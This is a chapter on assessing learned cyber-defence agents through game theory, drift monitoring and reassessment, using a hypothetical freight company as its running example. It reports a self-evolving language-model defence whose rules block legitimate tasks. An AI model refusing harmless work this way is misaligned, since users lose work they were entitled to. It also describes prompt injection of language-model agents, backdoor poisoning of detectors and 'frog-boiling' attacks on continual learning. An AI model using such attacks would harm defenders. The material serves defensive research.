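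In another ARCD trial, an agent defended a physical test network of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops against a real attack. It blocked particular connections at three stages of the attack, and the researchers judged each response suitable. This shows that a learned policy can operate real controls quickly enough to be useful. Three responses are too few to give a reliable success rate, because an agent that failed 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. As of 2024, the largest network that ARCD's trained agents had defended had around twenty machines, compared with the freight company's 2,000 laptops.

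In November 2026 Rice and colleagues still knew of no learned response policy in production. For now, a simulator result can support a claim that one agent does better than another against a stated attacker, if the difference is larger than chance would explain. It can also reveal a weakness, such as Cardiff's choice of the wrong policy, that the freight company should look for in its own agent. It can't be converted into an expected annual loss, because the penalties aren't in pounds and the attacker is active in almost every game. The company has no intruder on most days, so needless isolations will make up a larger share of its losses than they do in CAGE.

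The company can measure some of this before it lets the agent act. The trial suggested earlier for counting false alarms would also give a realistic rate of needless isolations, if staff checked each isolation the agent proposed. The trial wouldn't show how an intruder would react to being cut off, or whether a restored server would work correctly. To test those, the company would also need to stage attacks on an isolated copy of its network with the agent's controls switched on.

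## Estimating the worst case with game theory

KEEP did far worse against the hand-written Wrecker than against the standard attacker, and a more damaging attacker may exist. An assessor can use game theory to look for one systematically. The assessor treats attack and defence as a game, works out how each side would play if it understood the other's strategy, and keeps searching for more damaging attacks. The same calculation estimates how much of the loss a better defence could prevent.

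### A game with two defences and two attacks

Suppose the freight company can run its response agent with either of two policies. D1 concentrates on the laptops and D2 on the contracts server. An intruder can start with a malicious attachment (A1) or a stolen password (A2). These are the company's average losses per attack, in thousands of pounds:

| | A1: attachment | A2: stolen password |
|---|---|---|
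| D1: guards the laptops | 10 | 60 |
| D2: guards the server | 40 | 20 |

In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, so this attacker wants to make the company's loss as large as possible. If the company always runs D1, the attacker's best response (the strategy that does best against the company's choice) is A2, and the company loses 60. If it always runs D2, the best response is A1, and it loses 40.

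The company can do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing between policies at random with fixed probabilities. If it runs D1 with probability p, its expected losses are

against A1: 10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p

against A2: 60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p.

The two are equal when p is 2/7, and the company then loses 31.4 whichever attack it meets. With any other p, one of the attacks causes a larger loss. If the attacker uses A1 with probability 4/7 and A2 with probability 3/7, the company also loses 31.4 whichever policy it runs. These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The loss of 31.4 is called the value of the game.

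The attacker may know the probabilities, but the guarantee fails if the attacker can find out which policy is running tonight. An intruder who could tell would use A2 against D1 and A1 against D2, and the average loss would rise to

2/7 × 60 + 5/7 × 40 = 45.7.

Exploitability measures how much worse a strategy does against its best-responding opponent than the value of the game guarantees. For a defence σ,

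exploitability(σ) = maxₐ L(σ, a) − v,

where L(σ, a) is the expected loss to attack a, and v is the value. Always running D1 has an exploitability of 60 − 31.4 = 28.6, and the best mixture has an exploitability of zero. The company still loses £31,400 per attack with that mixture, so zero exploitability doesn't mean that a defence is safe. It means that no other way of combining D1 and D2 has a better worst case.

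### The double oracle algorithm

Nobody can write out a table of every policy that a response agent might learn. The double oracle algorithm, which dates from 2003, starts with a few strategies for each side and adds others as it finds them. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the loss for every pairing of the defences and attacks found so far.
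2. Find an equilibrium of that table.
3. Search for a best response to each side's equilibrium strategy.
4. Add any improvement to the table, and stop when neither side can find one.

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) explain in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium of the full game if every search finds a true best response. Researchers call the method policy-space response oracles (PSRO) when the strategies are learned policies found by reinforcement learning. Some versions search for both sides at once, but in the freight company's case the attacker searches first.

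Suppose the search finds A3, in which an intruder makes odd connections to the healthy dispatch server so that the response agent isolates it. A3 costs D1 50 and D2 45. The company's mixture now loses

2/7 × 50 + 5/7 × 45 = 46.4.

The earlier figure of 31.4 was correct when the attacker had only two attacks, but it understated the worst case by 15 once the attacker had a third attack.

The company then solves the game again with its existing policies. Its best option is to run D2 all the time, which loses 45 to A3. Changing how often it uses each policy therefore saves only 1.4, and whoever approves the budget now has a good reason to pay for retraining. The company trains a new policy, D3, against A3:

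| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| D2 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| D3 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

If the company runs D3 alone, it never loses more than 30. The attacker can still guarantee a loss of 30 by using the old mixture of A1 and A2, so the value of the game is now 30. D3 also doesn't depend on secrecy, because the company runs the same policy every night. But D3 would have come second out of three in a test against either of the original attacks, so an assessor who picked the winner of each test would never have chosen it.

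The original mixture of D1 and D2 had an exploitability of zero when the game had two attacks. Its exploitability rose to 1.4 (46.4 − 45) with the addition of A3, then to 16.4 (46.4 − 30) with the addition of D3. Adding D3 did not change the mixture or the attacks on it, but showed that more than a third of the loss to A3 was avoidable. A risk report should therefore give both the exploitability and the loss to the strongest known attack, here 46.4.

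In the next round, the assessor looks for an attack that causes D3 a loss of more than 30. If that search and a search for a better defence both fail, the algorithm stops.

### Results for cyber-defence agents

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, applied the double oracle algorithm to defenders trained by reinforcement learning. Every round requires new training runs, which are expensive. To shorten them, Palmer and colleagues used potential-based reward shaping, which adds

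γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step. Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, γ is the discount factor, and Φ scores how promising a state is. The agent learns sooner that it is making progress, but the additions largely cancel over a whole game, so they don't change which policy is best.

Palmer and colleagues also extended the algorithm to use multiple response oracles. The assessor can run several learning methods to find each best response and add their results to the same table, then compare competing kinds of defender against a common set of attackers. Using several methods also helps check the searches, because if one method finds a much more damaging attack than another, the weaker method missed something.

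*AI vs. AI*, a poster on the same framework (Miles, 2024), reports that the defenders' exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE 2 and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in PrimAITE, the simulator from Britain's ARCD programme. The final defence in each case was a group of agents, with weights taken from the equilibrium. The two simulators score games on different scales, so their figures can't be compared with each other.

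Miles defines exploitability as the extra payoff the attacker gets by switching from its current tactics to the best response the search has found. In the freight company's game, exploitability was 46.4 − 31.4 = 15 when A3 appeared. True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker with nothing better can keep its current tactics and gain zero. The figure of −12.50 therefore means that, chance aside, the newly trained attacker did worse than the attacker's existing tactics.

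Miles treats a figure of zero or below as the desired outcome, since the attacker has failed to find an improvement. This may mean the defence has become very hard to beat, but a poor search would produce the same result. In PrimAITE, where the attacker searched with a genetic algorithm instead of reinforcement learning, it still found a small improvement, which shows that the search could at least match the existing tactics.

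There is little other evidence of this kind. *PoolFlip* (2025), which used PSRO to train defenders against evolving attackers, says PSRO is only beginning to be used in intrusion detection, malware analysis and network defence.

### Larger networks and cheaper calculations

Best responses become hard to find as networks grow. A defender who can isolate any combination of 20 machines has more than a million options at each step. *CyGym* (2025) introduced a network simulator and a double oracle method called DOAR. DOAR uses a learned estimate of each action's value to build up a combination of actions, instead of trying every combination.

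Lanier and Vorobeychik made DOAR practical for larger networks with MetaDOAR, which adds a model that first selects a few devices worth acting on. The number of devices selected grows slowly, from one in a network of 10 to four in a network of 10,000. MetaDOAR also stores its estimates of each action's value and reuses them when the relevant part of the network seems unchanged.

They compared it with DOAR and five other learning methods in simulated networks of up to 10,000 devices. The scores are average player utility per device at equilibrium, and higher is better:

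| Devices | DOAR | Best of the other five | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 | 50.01 | 51.52 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 2.27 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

MetaDOAR came first at every size, and its memory use stayed at about 1.4 GB. The range easily covers the freight company's 2,000 laptops.

However, these scores are very weak evidence about the company's worst case. They measure utility, not exploitability, and they seem to average the attacker's utility with the defender's, so a stronger attacker could raise them as easily as a stronger defender. (Lanier and Vorobeychik define their game as strictly zero-sum, which would make that average always zero.) Each score also comes from only two runs, and at 10 devices, MetaDOAR's lead of 1.5 is far smaller than its margin of error of 23.

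Selecting only a few devices can also mean leaving out the one that matters. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that the resulting loss is at most

Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the most that the selection can cost in any one state. They used a discount factor of 0.99, so a selection that costs up to half a point in a single state could cost as much as 50 points over a game. The proof also assumes that the method knows exactly what each action is worth, and it ignores errors from reusing old estimates.

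Filling in the table of losses also takes a lot of computing time. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify simulating games as the main bottleneck in PSRO's running time. If each side has 14 policies, there are 196 pairings, and simulating each pairing four times takes 784 games. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) simulate some of the pairings and train a model to predict the losses for the rest.

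This can work because many entries in the table have no effect on the answer. To check an equilibrium, one needs to know how every defence does against the attacks that the equilibrium uses, and how every attack does against the defences that it uses. If there are n_D defences and n_A attacks, and the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A of them, the number of pairings that matter is

n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A.

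When each side has 21 policies and the equilibrium uses two from each, only 80 of the 441 pairings matter. If it uses 12 from each, 360 matter, and most of the saving disappears.

Lanier and colleagues measured exploitability as the most that either player could gain by switching strategy, as a fraction of the full range of payoffs. In an artificial game where two of each side's policies mattered, their method reached 0.024 after 256 simulated games, compared with 0.091 for the next-best method on the same budget. Simulating every pairing took 784 games and reached 0.036, though the difference from 0.024 may be due to chance. In a game about dividing soldiers among battlefields, where 12 policies mattered, their method reached 0.082, which was again better than its rivals on the same budget but worse than the 0.045 reached by simulating every pairing.

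They also tested the method on two network simulators. In one, the machines are language-model agents that an attacker can subvert by prompt injection, much as an intruder might mislead the freight company's analyst. The new method found the least exploitable strategies when the budget was smallest. But each side had only six or seven policies in these tests, and the researchers measured exploitability only against those policies. The freight company's first mixture also had an exploitability of zero against the known policies, until somebody found A3. The saving is still useful, because a company could use it for more rounds of search or a more realistic simulator.

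### What the search can miss

Calculating exploitability exactly means following every course a game could take, which is impossible for large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead estimated it by training an opponent to beat a fixed policy. Their estimate converged to the exact figure in small games, and in large games their opponent learned to exploit an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play. A policy can therefore be very strong against most opponents and still have a weakness that only an opponent trained to beat it finds.

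An attack found in this way gives a lower bound on the worst case. The freight company's mixture loses 46.4 to A3, so its worst case is at least 46.4. A search that finds nothing worse doesn't give an upper bound. If the value of the game is known, the attack also gives a lower bound on exploitability. But an assessor usually has to estimate the value, and an error in that estimate can make exploitability look too high or too low. Before the company trained D3, it would have estimated the value at 45 and the mixture's exploitability at 1.4 instead of 16.4.

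The algorithm is also no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when the best responses are approximate. In Lanier and Vorobeychik's runs with 1,000 devices, the estimated value rose quickly in the first three rounds and then levelled off. This could mean that the runs were near an equilibrium, or that the training method could no longer find improvements that existed.

An assessor can make a failed search more informative. They can start from the strongest known attack and keep it as the answer if training finds nothing better, which avoids results like −12.50. Running several learning methods from different random starting points shows how much the answer depends on the method. The assessor can also plant a known weakness in a copy of the policy and see whether the search finds it.

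The search can find only attacks that the simulator allows. It could find A3 only if the simulated intruder could make odd connections and the simulated response agent would react to them. An attacker can't learn to write a cover story in a simulator that has no log text. Lanier and Vorobeychik's settings switched off zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Scoring faults, such as CAGE 4's penalty for restores that never happened, would also cause errors in the table of losses.

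The algorithm accepts hand-written strategies alongside learned ones, so when a real incident or a human tester reveals an attack missing from the simulator, the company can add it to the simulator and to the table as another column. This makes the worst-case estimate more complete over time, but it still covers only the actions the simulator includes. A report that gives the estimate should list those actions.

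### Attackers with aims of their own

The zero-sum assumption can also fail because some attackers are not trying to maximise the defender's loss. A thief who wants the freight company's contracts would rather stay unnoticed than stop its lorries, so would not use A3. The original mixture loses 31.4 to this thief and 46.4 to an extortionist who wants to cause a stoppage. Switching to D3 reduces the loss per attack by 16.4 against the extortionist but only 1.4 against the thief.

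If the company assumes the worst of every attacker, its loss to the listed attacks can't exceed the estimate, but the assumption can lead to a poor choice of defence. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) gives an example in which the attacker prefers target 1 whatever the defender does. A defender who chooses the strategy with the best guaranteed result can expect a payoff of −1. Defending target 1 gives a payoff of 0, because the attacker won't choose the alternative that the first strategy guards against.

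A general-sum game deals with this by giving each player a separate payoff. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2019) uses one to model a contest over ten servers. The attacker probes servers to take control of them, and each probe reduces its payoff. The defender can wipe and reinstall a server, which removes the attacker but takes the server offline for seven time steps. In the main scenario, the defender wants servers that are online and under its control, while the attacker benefits when a server is either under its control or offline.

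General-sum games are harder to solve, and they can have several equilibria with very different payoffs, so the algorithm's answer may depend on where it started. Eghtesad and colleagues found that in their game, starting from hand-written strategies or from players that did nothing led to almost the same payoffs, and about four rounds of training for each side were enough. Results in other games may depend more on the starting point. The company must also estimate what attackers want, which is harder than estimating its own losses. In *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Huang and Zhu (2019) let the defender start with a belief about the attacker's type and update it as the attacker acts.

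In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. This suits security fairly well, because the defender has to install its defences before an intruder can study them. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) uses such a game to decide where to place a limited number of detectors, and assumes that the attacker knows the defender's strategy perfectly.

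A Stackelberg model can also include deterrence, which a table of losses per attack leaves out. In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), the attacker sees the defence, then chooses a route and an amount of effort, a. The attacker's payoff is

aΘ − g(a),

where Θ is the return on each unit of effort along that route, and g(a) is the cost of the effort. If the cost is ca²/2, for some constant c, the attacker does best by choosing an effort of Θ/c, and the defender's loss is

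aΘ = Θ²/c.

If the company halves the return on the attacker's best route, and no other route becomes better, its loss falls by three quarters, because the attacker makes half the effort and each unit does half the damage. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) applies similar reasoning to spending on testing and incident response. The attacker in this model pays in advance to search for a flaw, and may decide not to if the defender is likely to find the flaw first or repair the damage quickly.

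The freight company may not know whether an intruder has studied its defences. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* finds that this doesn't matter for one class of security games, because the defender should play the same strategy whether it commits first or both sides move at once. A wrong model of the attacker is probably a bigger worry, since real attackers make mistakes and may not choose a best response. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) proposes guarding against this with a quantal model, in which the attacker is more likely to choose a better option than a worse one but doesn't always choose the best.

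### The cost of preparing for the worst

Preparing for the most damaging attacker can make a defence worse against ordinary ones. Many criminals will keep sending attachments whatever the freight company does. D1 loses 10 to them, and D3 loses 30. Suppose a share s of attackers adapts and uses A2 whenever the company runs D1. The average loss under D1 is then

10(1 − s) + 60s = 10 + 50s,

while D3 still loses 30. D1 is the better choice if fewer than 40% of attackers adapt, although running it gives more of them a reason to.

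In Eghtesad and colleagues' results, the defender's learned mixture scored 87.84 points against a simple attacker, while one of the hand-written rules scored 93.01. Against the learned attacker, the mixture scored 92.38 and the rule 91.32. The mixture was therefore 5.17 points worse against the simple attacker and 1.06 better against the learned one, so its average score is higher only if more than 83% of attackers resemble the learned one. This comparison is probably biased against the mixture, because the learned attacker had trained against the mixture and not against the rule. An attacker trained to beat the rule might do considerably more damage.

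If the company's owners can tolerate a worst case of £40,000 per attack, it can compromise by running D1 a third of the time and D3 the rest. This lowers its loss to ordinary attachments from £30,000 to about £23,300, but raises its loss to the most damaging of the three attacks to £40,000. In this game, the £40,000 limit holds even if attackers can tell which policy is running.

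## Reassessing a defence that keeps learning

Each test described so far examines one version of a defence at one point in time. The freight company retrains both detectors every month, and its attackers change their methods too, so a result from January may be a poor guide to the risk in June. Repeating every test every month would cost too much. The company therefore needs to know which changes make an old result unreliable and how to detect them.

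### Why an estimate goes out of date

Ordinary drift happens without an attacker. If the company installs new dispatch software, its connection records will look different the next morning. Malware also drifts. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) separates changes caused by malware authors' build tools, such as a new compiler version, from changes the authors make to avoid detection.

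Those deliberate changes come from attackers who learn. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, which presumably shows them what to change. Attackers can also influence what the defence learns, for instance by misleading the analyst whose verdicts become training labels.

| Cause | What monitoring tends to show | What staff may take it for |
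|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift | Scores for harmless activity shift on many machines at once, and false alarms rise | An intrusion |
| Attackers who learn | Scores for harmless activity stay the same, alarms fall, and staff find more intrusions by other means | A quiet month |
| Attackers who influence learning | Alarms fall, the definition of "normal" moves, and tests on recent data look good | Successful retraining |

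The company can separate some of these causes by keeping old detectors and old test attacks. Suppose it runs January's and June's file detectors on malicious files from both months, and they catch these shares:

| | January's files | June's files |
|---|---|---|
| January's detector | 95% | 80% |
| June's detector | 78% | 93% |

A routine check of each detector on its own month's files would show only a small fall, from 95% to 93%, and would miss two changes. January's detector does much worse on June's files, so the attacks have changed. June's detector also misses many files that January's caught, so retraining has made it worse in some respects. June's files have to include ones that the detectors missed and staff found later, or the test will overstate how well the current detector performs.

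Poisoning or forgetting could explain why the defence now misses more of January's files. *SEED* (2026) describes catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material damages what a model learned earlier, and notes that it matters because old malware families reappear. Forgetting probably affects many kinds of file that were absent from recent training data. If most of the newly missed files share one odd feature, poisoning is more likely.

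### A poisoning attack that raises no alarm

Suppose a simple rule watches how much data a clerk's laptop copies from the contracts server each day. It raises an alarm if the day's total exceeds 1.5 times a running average. After each day without an alarm, it updates the average:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × today's traffic.

The average starts at 100 megabytes, so the limit is 150. An intruder then copies just enough each day to keep the total barely under the limit. After one day the average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 105. Both the average and the limit have risen by 5%, and they rise by another 5% every day that the intruder continues. After 30 days the limit is

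150 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ 648 megabytes.

By then the laptop has copied about 10 gigabytes, 3 for ordinary work and 7 for the intruder. The intruder would have copied only 1.5 gigabytes if the limit had stayed at 150 megabytes. After about two months, the intruder could copy 3 gigabytes in one night, as in the running example, without triggering an alarm.

*Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (Dey, Velay and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of attack "frog-boiling" and points out that continual training, the usual remedy for drift, makes it possible. Slower learning slows the attack, but it also slows the defence's adjustment to genuine changes. If each new day had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit would reach only 174 megabytes after 30 days. But after a genuine change in the clerk's work, the average would take 69 days to cover half the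 difference, instead of about 7.

A fixed baseline is a better safeguard. The company records the average from a period that staff have checked, here 100 megabytes, and doesn't let the rule update it. A second alarm sounds if a day's traffic passes twice that figure. The intruder's traffic would set off this alarm on the seventh day, when it reached 201 megabytes. By then the intruder would have stolen about half a gigabyte.

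An intruder who knew about the reference could stay just below 200 megabytes a day and still take about 2.8 gigabytes in 30 days. A limit on the monthly total would help. Traffic just below the daily limit every day is also suspicious, since ordinary traffic varies and averages two thirds of the limit. The reference will eventually need replacing. If the clerk's ordinary traffic grew by 5% a month, it would pass 200 megabytes in a little over a year. Staff should check the traffic behind each new reference, since automatic updates would bring back the original problem.

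A reference for traffic volume can't reveal every kind of poisoning. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in network detectors by altering as little as 0.001% of the training data, or 20 records in two million. The detectors performed almost normally on clean traffic, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoors. Spelter and colleagues propose looking for them by comparing the detector's behaviour with that of a baseline model.

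### When reacting works as well as planning

Despite these attacks, learning from experience can be a good defence. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) compared a defender who reacts to past attacks with one who fixes a defence in advance.

In the model, an attacker moves through a network in a series of steps and collects a reward for each machine reached. In each round, the defender divides a budget B among the steps, the attacker sees the allocation and chooses a route, and the defender then learns which route the attacker chose. If the defender spends d(e) on step e, using that step costs the attacker d(e)/w(e), where w(e) measures how hard the step is to defend. The attacker's profit is the reward minus the cost.

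The reactive defender gives each known step a share of the budget in proportion to

β^(−n(e)/w(e)),

where n(e) is the number of past attacks that used the step, and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose the freight company divides its budget between attachments and stolen passwords, with w(e) equal to 1 for both and β fixed at 0.8. Each attack then multiplies the weight of the route it used by 1.25. After five attacks by attachment and one by password, attachments get 71% of the budget. One more password attack lowers that to 66%, whereas a defender who responded only to the latest attack would have moved everything to passwords.

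Barth and colleagues measure this strategy by its regret, which is how much worse the defender did than the best fixed allocation chosen with hindsight. They prove that after T attacks, the attacker's average profit exceeds what it would have been under that allocation by at most

B√(log|E| / 2T) + B(log|E| + m)/T,

where |E| is the number of steps and m is the average of 1/w(e). With ten steps that are equally hard to defend, and w(e) again equal to 1, the limit is 0.25B after 40 attacks, 0.14B after 100 and 0.01B after 10,000. The freight company faces 40 relevant attachments a year, so the guarantee would mean little for the first few years. Low regret also doesn't mean low losses. If every fixed allocation leaves the company open to profitable attacks, a reactive defender with almost no regret will suffer them too.

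The reactive defender has one clear advantage in that it doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. Suppose ten machines are equally exposed but only one holds anything valuable. A planner who can't tell which one will spread the budget evenly, and the attacker will get ten times the return they would get if the whole budget protected that machine. The reactive defender learns which machine matters by seeing where the attacks go.

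The comparison depends on three main assumptions: no single attack is catastrophic, the defender can move the budget without penalty, and the defender sees every attack afterwards. The freight company could meet the second assumption by moving staff time from email security to password security. But a £5 million ransomware attack might close the company before it could apply the lesson. The company might also never notice that someone had stolen its contracts.

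### Attackers who exploit the learning rule

The proof holds even if the attacker knows the rule. Suppose an intruder sends 20 malicious attachments as decoys, so that the company will neglect passwords. If the company starts with 100 units split evenly between the two defences, it ends with 99% of them on attachments, and a password attack costs the intruder about 1 unit instead of 50. But in the model the decoys cost about 1,670 units in total, far more than the 49 or so they save on a password attack.

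A decoy doesn't have to succeed, so a script can send decoys for almost nothing however well the company defends against attachments. The model therefore wrongly assumes that spending on defence raises the cost of every attempt. The company could limit the damage by counting only attacks that would have worked, or by guaranteeing every route a minimum share of the budget.

Frog-boiling violates a different assumption, that the defender identifies each attack afterwards. The traffic rule records the intruder's copying as normal, so it learns to accept the copying when it should learn to flag it. A guarantee about learning from known attacks can't cover an attack the defence has labelled harmless.

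The benchmark is also weak if attackers keep improving. Barth and colleagues compare their defender with the best fixed allocation, and say the result extends to a comparison with a planner who reallocates a fixed number of times. A company could do nearly as well as the best fixed allocation over three years while its losses rose every month.

### Results from defences that update

Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, studied response agents whose attackers gain new abilities. They used the CAGE 2 network and added two attacker actions. One floods a machine with traffic, and the other is a stealthy break-in that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. They trained attackers to use these actions, then retrained KEEP, one of the defenders discussed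 earlier, against them. These are KEEP's average scores, where zero is the best possible:

| New attacker actions | Trained attacker, before retraining | Trained attacker, after | B-line attacker, before | B-line attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −14.9 | −17.8 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −14.9 | −19.1 |
| Stealth | −757.5 | −55.2 | −14.9 | −24.9 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −14.9 | −21.2 |

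Retraining made KEEP much better at defending against the new attackers. With both actions available, the attacker disrupted the operational server in 63% of time steps before retraining and in none afterwards. In the stealth setting, however, KEEP lost two thirds more points to B-line, one of the older attackers, than it had before retraining, though Potteiger and colleagues call the loss against older attackers marginal. They tested the retrained KEEP only against attackers it had trained on. A new attacker trained to beat it might undo much of the gain, as happened to the learned image defence in *The Adaptive Arms Race*.

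A risk estimate can also become outdated even if attackers gain no new actions. The scripted attackers never disrupted the operational server when Cardiff, the contest winner, defended it, but an attacker that had the same actions and was trained against Cardiff disrupted the server in 66% of time steps.

Language-model defences can update without retraining. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), a judge model read the record of each completed task. If it found harm, the system wrote a rule describing what to check for, and the agent consulted relevant rules in later tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded on 23.4% of harmful requests with no defence, 13.4% when the system stopped writing rules after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when it continued. The rules from the first 100 requests therefore provided most of the benefit.

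The judge also labelled some legitimate tasks harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. On one set of harmless tasks, a different agent scored 66.9% with no rules, 64.7% with a frozen set and 63.1% when it kept adding rules. The freight company's retraining could multiply the analyst's false alarms in the same way. Le and colleagues tested chatbots and software agents, so their percentages don't apply to network defences.

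Updates work well when the company can trust its data. *IDSForge* (2026) describes a network detector that learned from each day's harmless traffic over a five-day dataset. Its F1 score on attacks from the whole week rose from 97.55% after the first day to 99.65%. But the researchers already knew which traffic was harmless, whereas a frog-boiling attacker tries to get malicious traffic accepted as harmless.

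### Estimating risk continually

Some researchers want to replace periodic assessments with a running estimate. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a program that predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings and measures how far it departs from the prediction. The program then infers whether the data, the hardware or the model explains the difference, and adjusts their use to keep the total risk within a budget:

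R_data + R_hardware + R_model ≤ B_data + B_hardware + B_model.

They describe this split as an approximation, because the three sources interact and behaviour alone may not identify which one is responsible. In a poisoned detector, for example, the fault begins in the data and ends up in the model. The total risk can also be within budget when the risk from one source is not. With budgets of 3, 1 and 2 and estimated risks of 5, 0.2 and 0.5, the total of 5.7 is within the limit of 6, but the data risk of 5 exceeds its budget of 3.

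Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees under stated assumptions, but someone still has to decide how much harm each outcome would cause. A slow attack may also cause little surprise on any one day. CENTRY tracks long-term changes separately from daily ones, which should help, but the freight company would still want a fixed reference that the program can't update.

A smaller step would be to monitor the error rate. Banerjee and Raju describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones to detect harmful changes while limiting false alarms. The freight company could supply the true labels by having staff check 50 of the analyst's verdicts a week, chosen at random so that an attacker can't predict which ones will be checked.

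### A reassessment procedure

The company could reassess its defence in five steps:

1. Record the version of every part.
2. Keep some attacks out of training.
3. Decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment.
4. Retest the whole system when any part changes.
5. Keep an earlier version ready to restore.

The record should include the models, thresholds, training data, response policy and the analyst's instructions. It should also include the version of the language model behind the analyst, which a supplier may change. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the provider of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't alter or withdraw a copy already in use.

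The held-out attacks should include old ones, to reveal forgetting, and new ones from an adaptive test of the current version. The company must never use them for retraining. It should compare results file by file, because two versions could each catch 190 of 200 attacks but miss a different ten. If engineers keep adjusting the detector until it passes, the held-out attacks have in effect become training data, and the company needs a new set.

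| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| Traffic passes the fixed reference | Look for an intruder before the next retraining |
| A new detector misses more than five of 200 held-out attacks that its predecessor caught | Keep the old version and examine the missed attacks |
| Any part changes, including a threshold or the analyst's instructions | Replay stored intrusions through all four parts |
| An incident reveals a method missing from the threat model | Add it to the threat model and the tests |
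| Six months pass | Review the threat model and repeat the adaptive test |

The numbers would depend on how much risk the company tolerates. The triggers for reassessment should include a set date, even if the company has good drift detection. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) studies retraining a detector only when its data have measurably changed, which saves work. But an attacker who changes the data slowly enough might never set off such a trigger.

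The whole system needs retesting because improving one part can make another perform worse, as in the self-driving experiment. A new file detector that scored the malicious invoice 0.2 instead of 0.4 would do no worse in its own test, but the analyst might then close the alert about the night-time copying. Replaying stored intrusions would reveal this problem with little effort, and the company could reserve the full adaptive test for changes that alter verdicts or actions.

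Rollback has to restore a detector trained before the tampering began. Suppose a company retrains its detector on the first of each month, and its staff discover on 20 May that an intruder has been influencing the training data since 10 March. The company should suspect the April and May detectors and restore the one from 1 March. It also has to quarantine the data collected since 10 March. Many systems reuse a store of old examples in every update to prevent forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that one corrupted example in this store will affect every later update.

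Dey and colleagues' design includes a store of past harmless events for rebuilding models. The system fills it partly by sampling events that looked normal at the time, so a slow attack could enter the store as well. Dating every entry would let staff remove the suspect ones. The detector from March will also miss attacks that have appeared since, so the company might have people review more alerts until it has retrained the detector on checked data.

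### How long a threat model stays current

The six-month trigger reflects how quickly attackers' tools improve. On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on its index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

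The delay matters because a closed model's developer can monitor and ban users, but nobody can recall a model that criminals have downloaded. AISI describes the delay as preparation time for defenders. The freight company could use it to test its defences now with the strongest closed model it can obtain. The results would give it a rough forecast of what an attacker could do with a downloaded model by the middle of 2027. If the test takes two months and fixing the weaknesses takes three, the company would have a month or two to spare.

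That margin is small, and other estimates would remove it. AISI put the gap at four to seven months for two slightly older open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If the gap were four months, the company would finish a month late. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, so its figures don't show how soon open-weight models will match closed ones at evading learned defences.

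Estimates of the gap also go out of date. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days on 3 December. None of these figures measures hacking skill, so they can't replace the October estimate.

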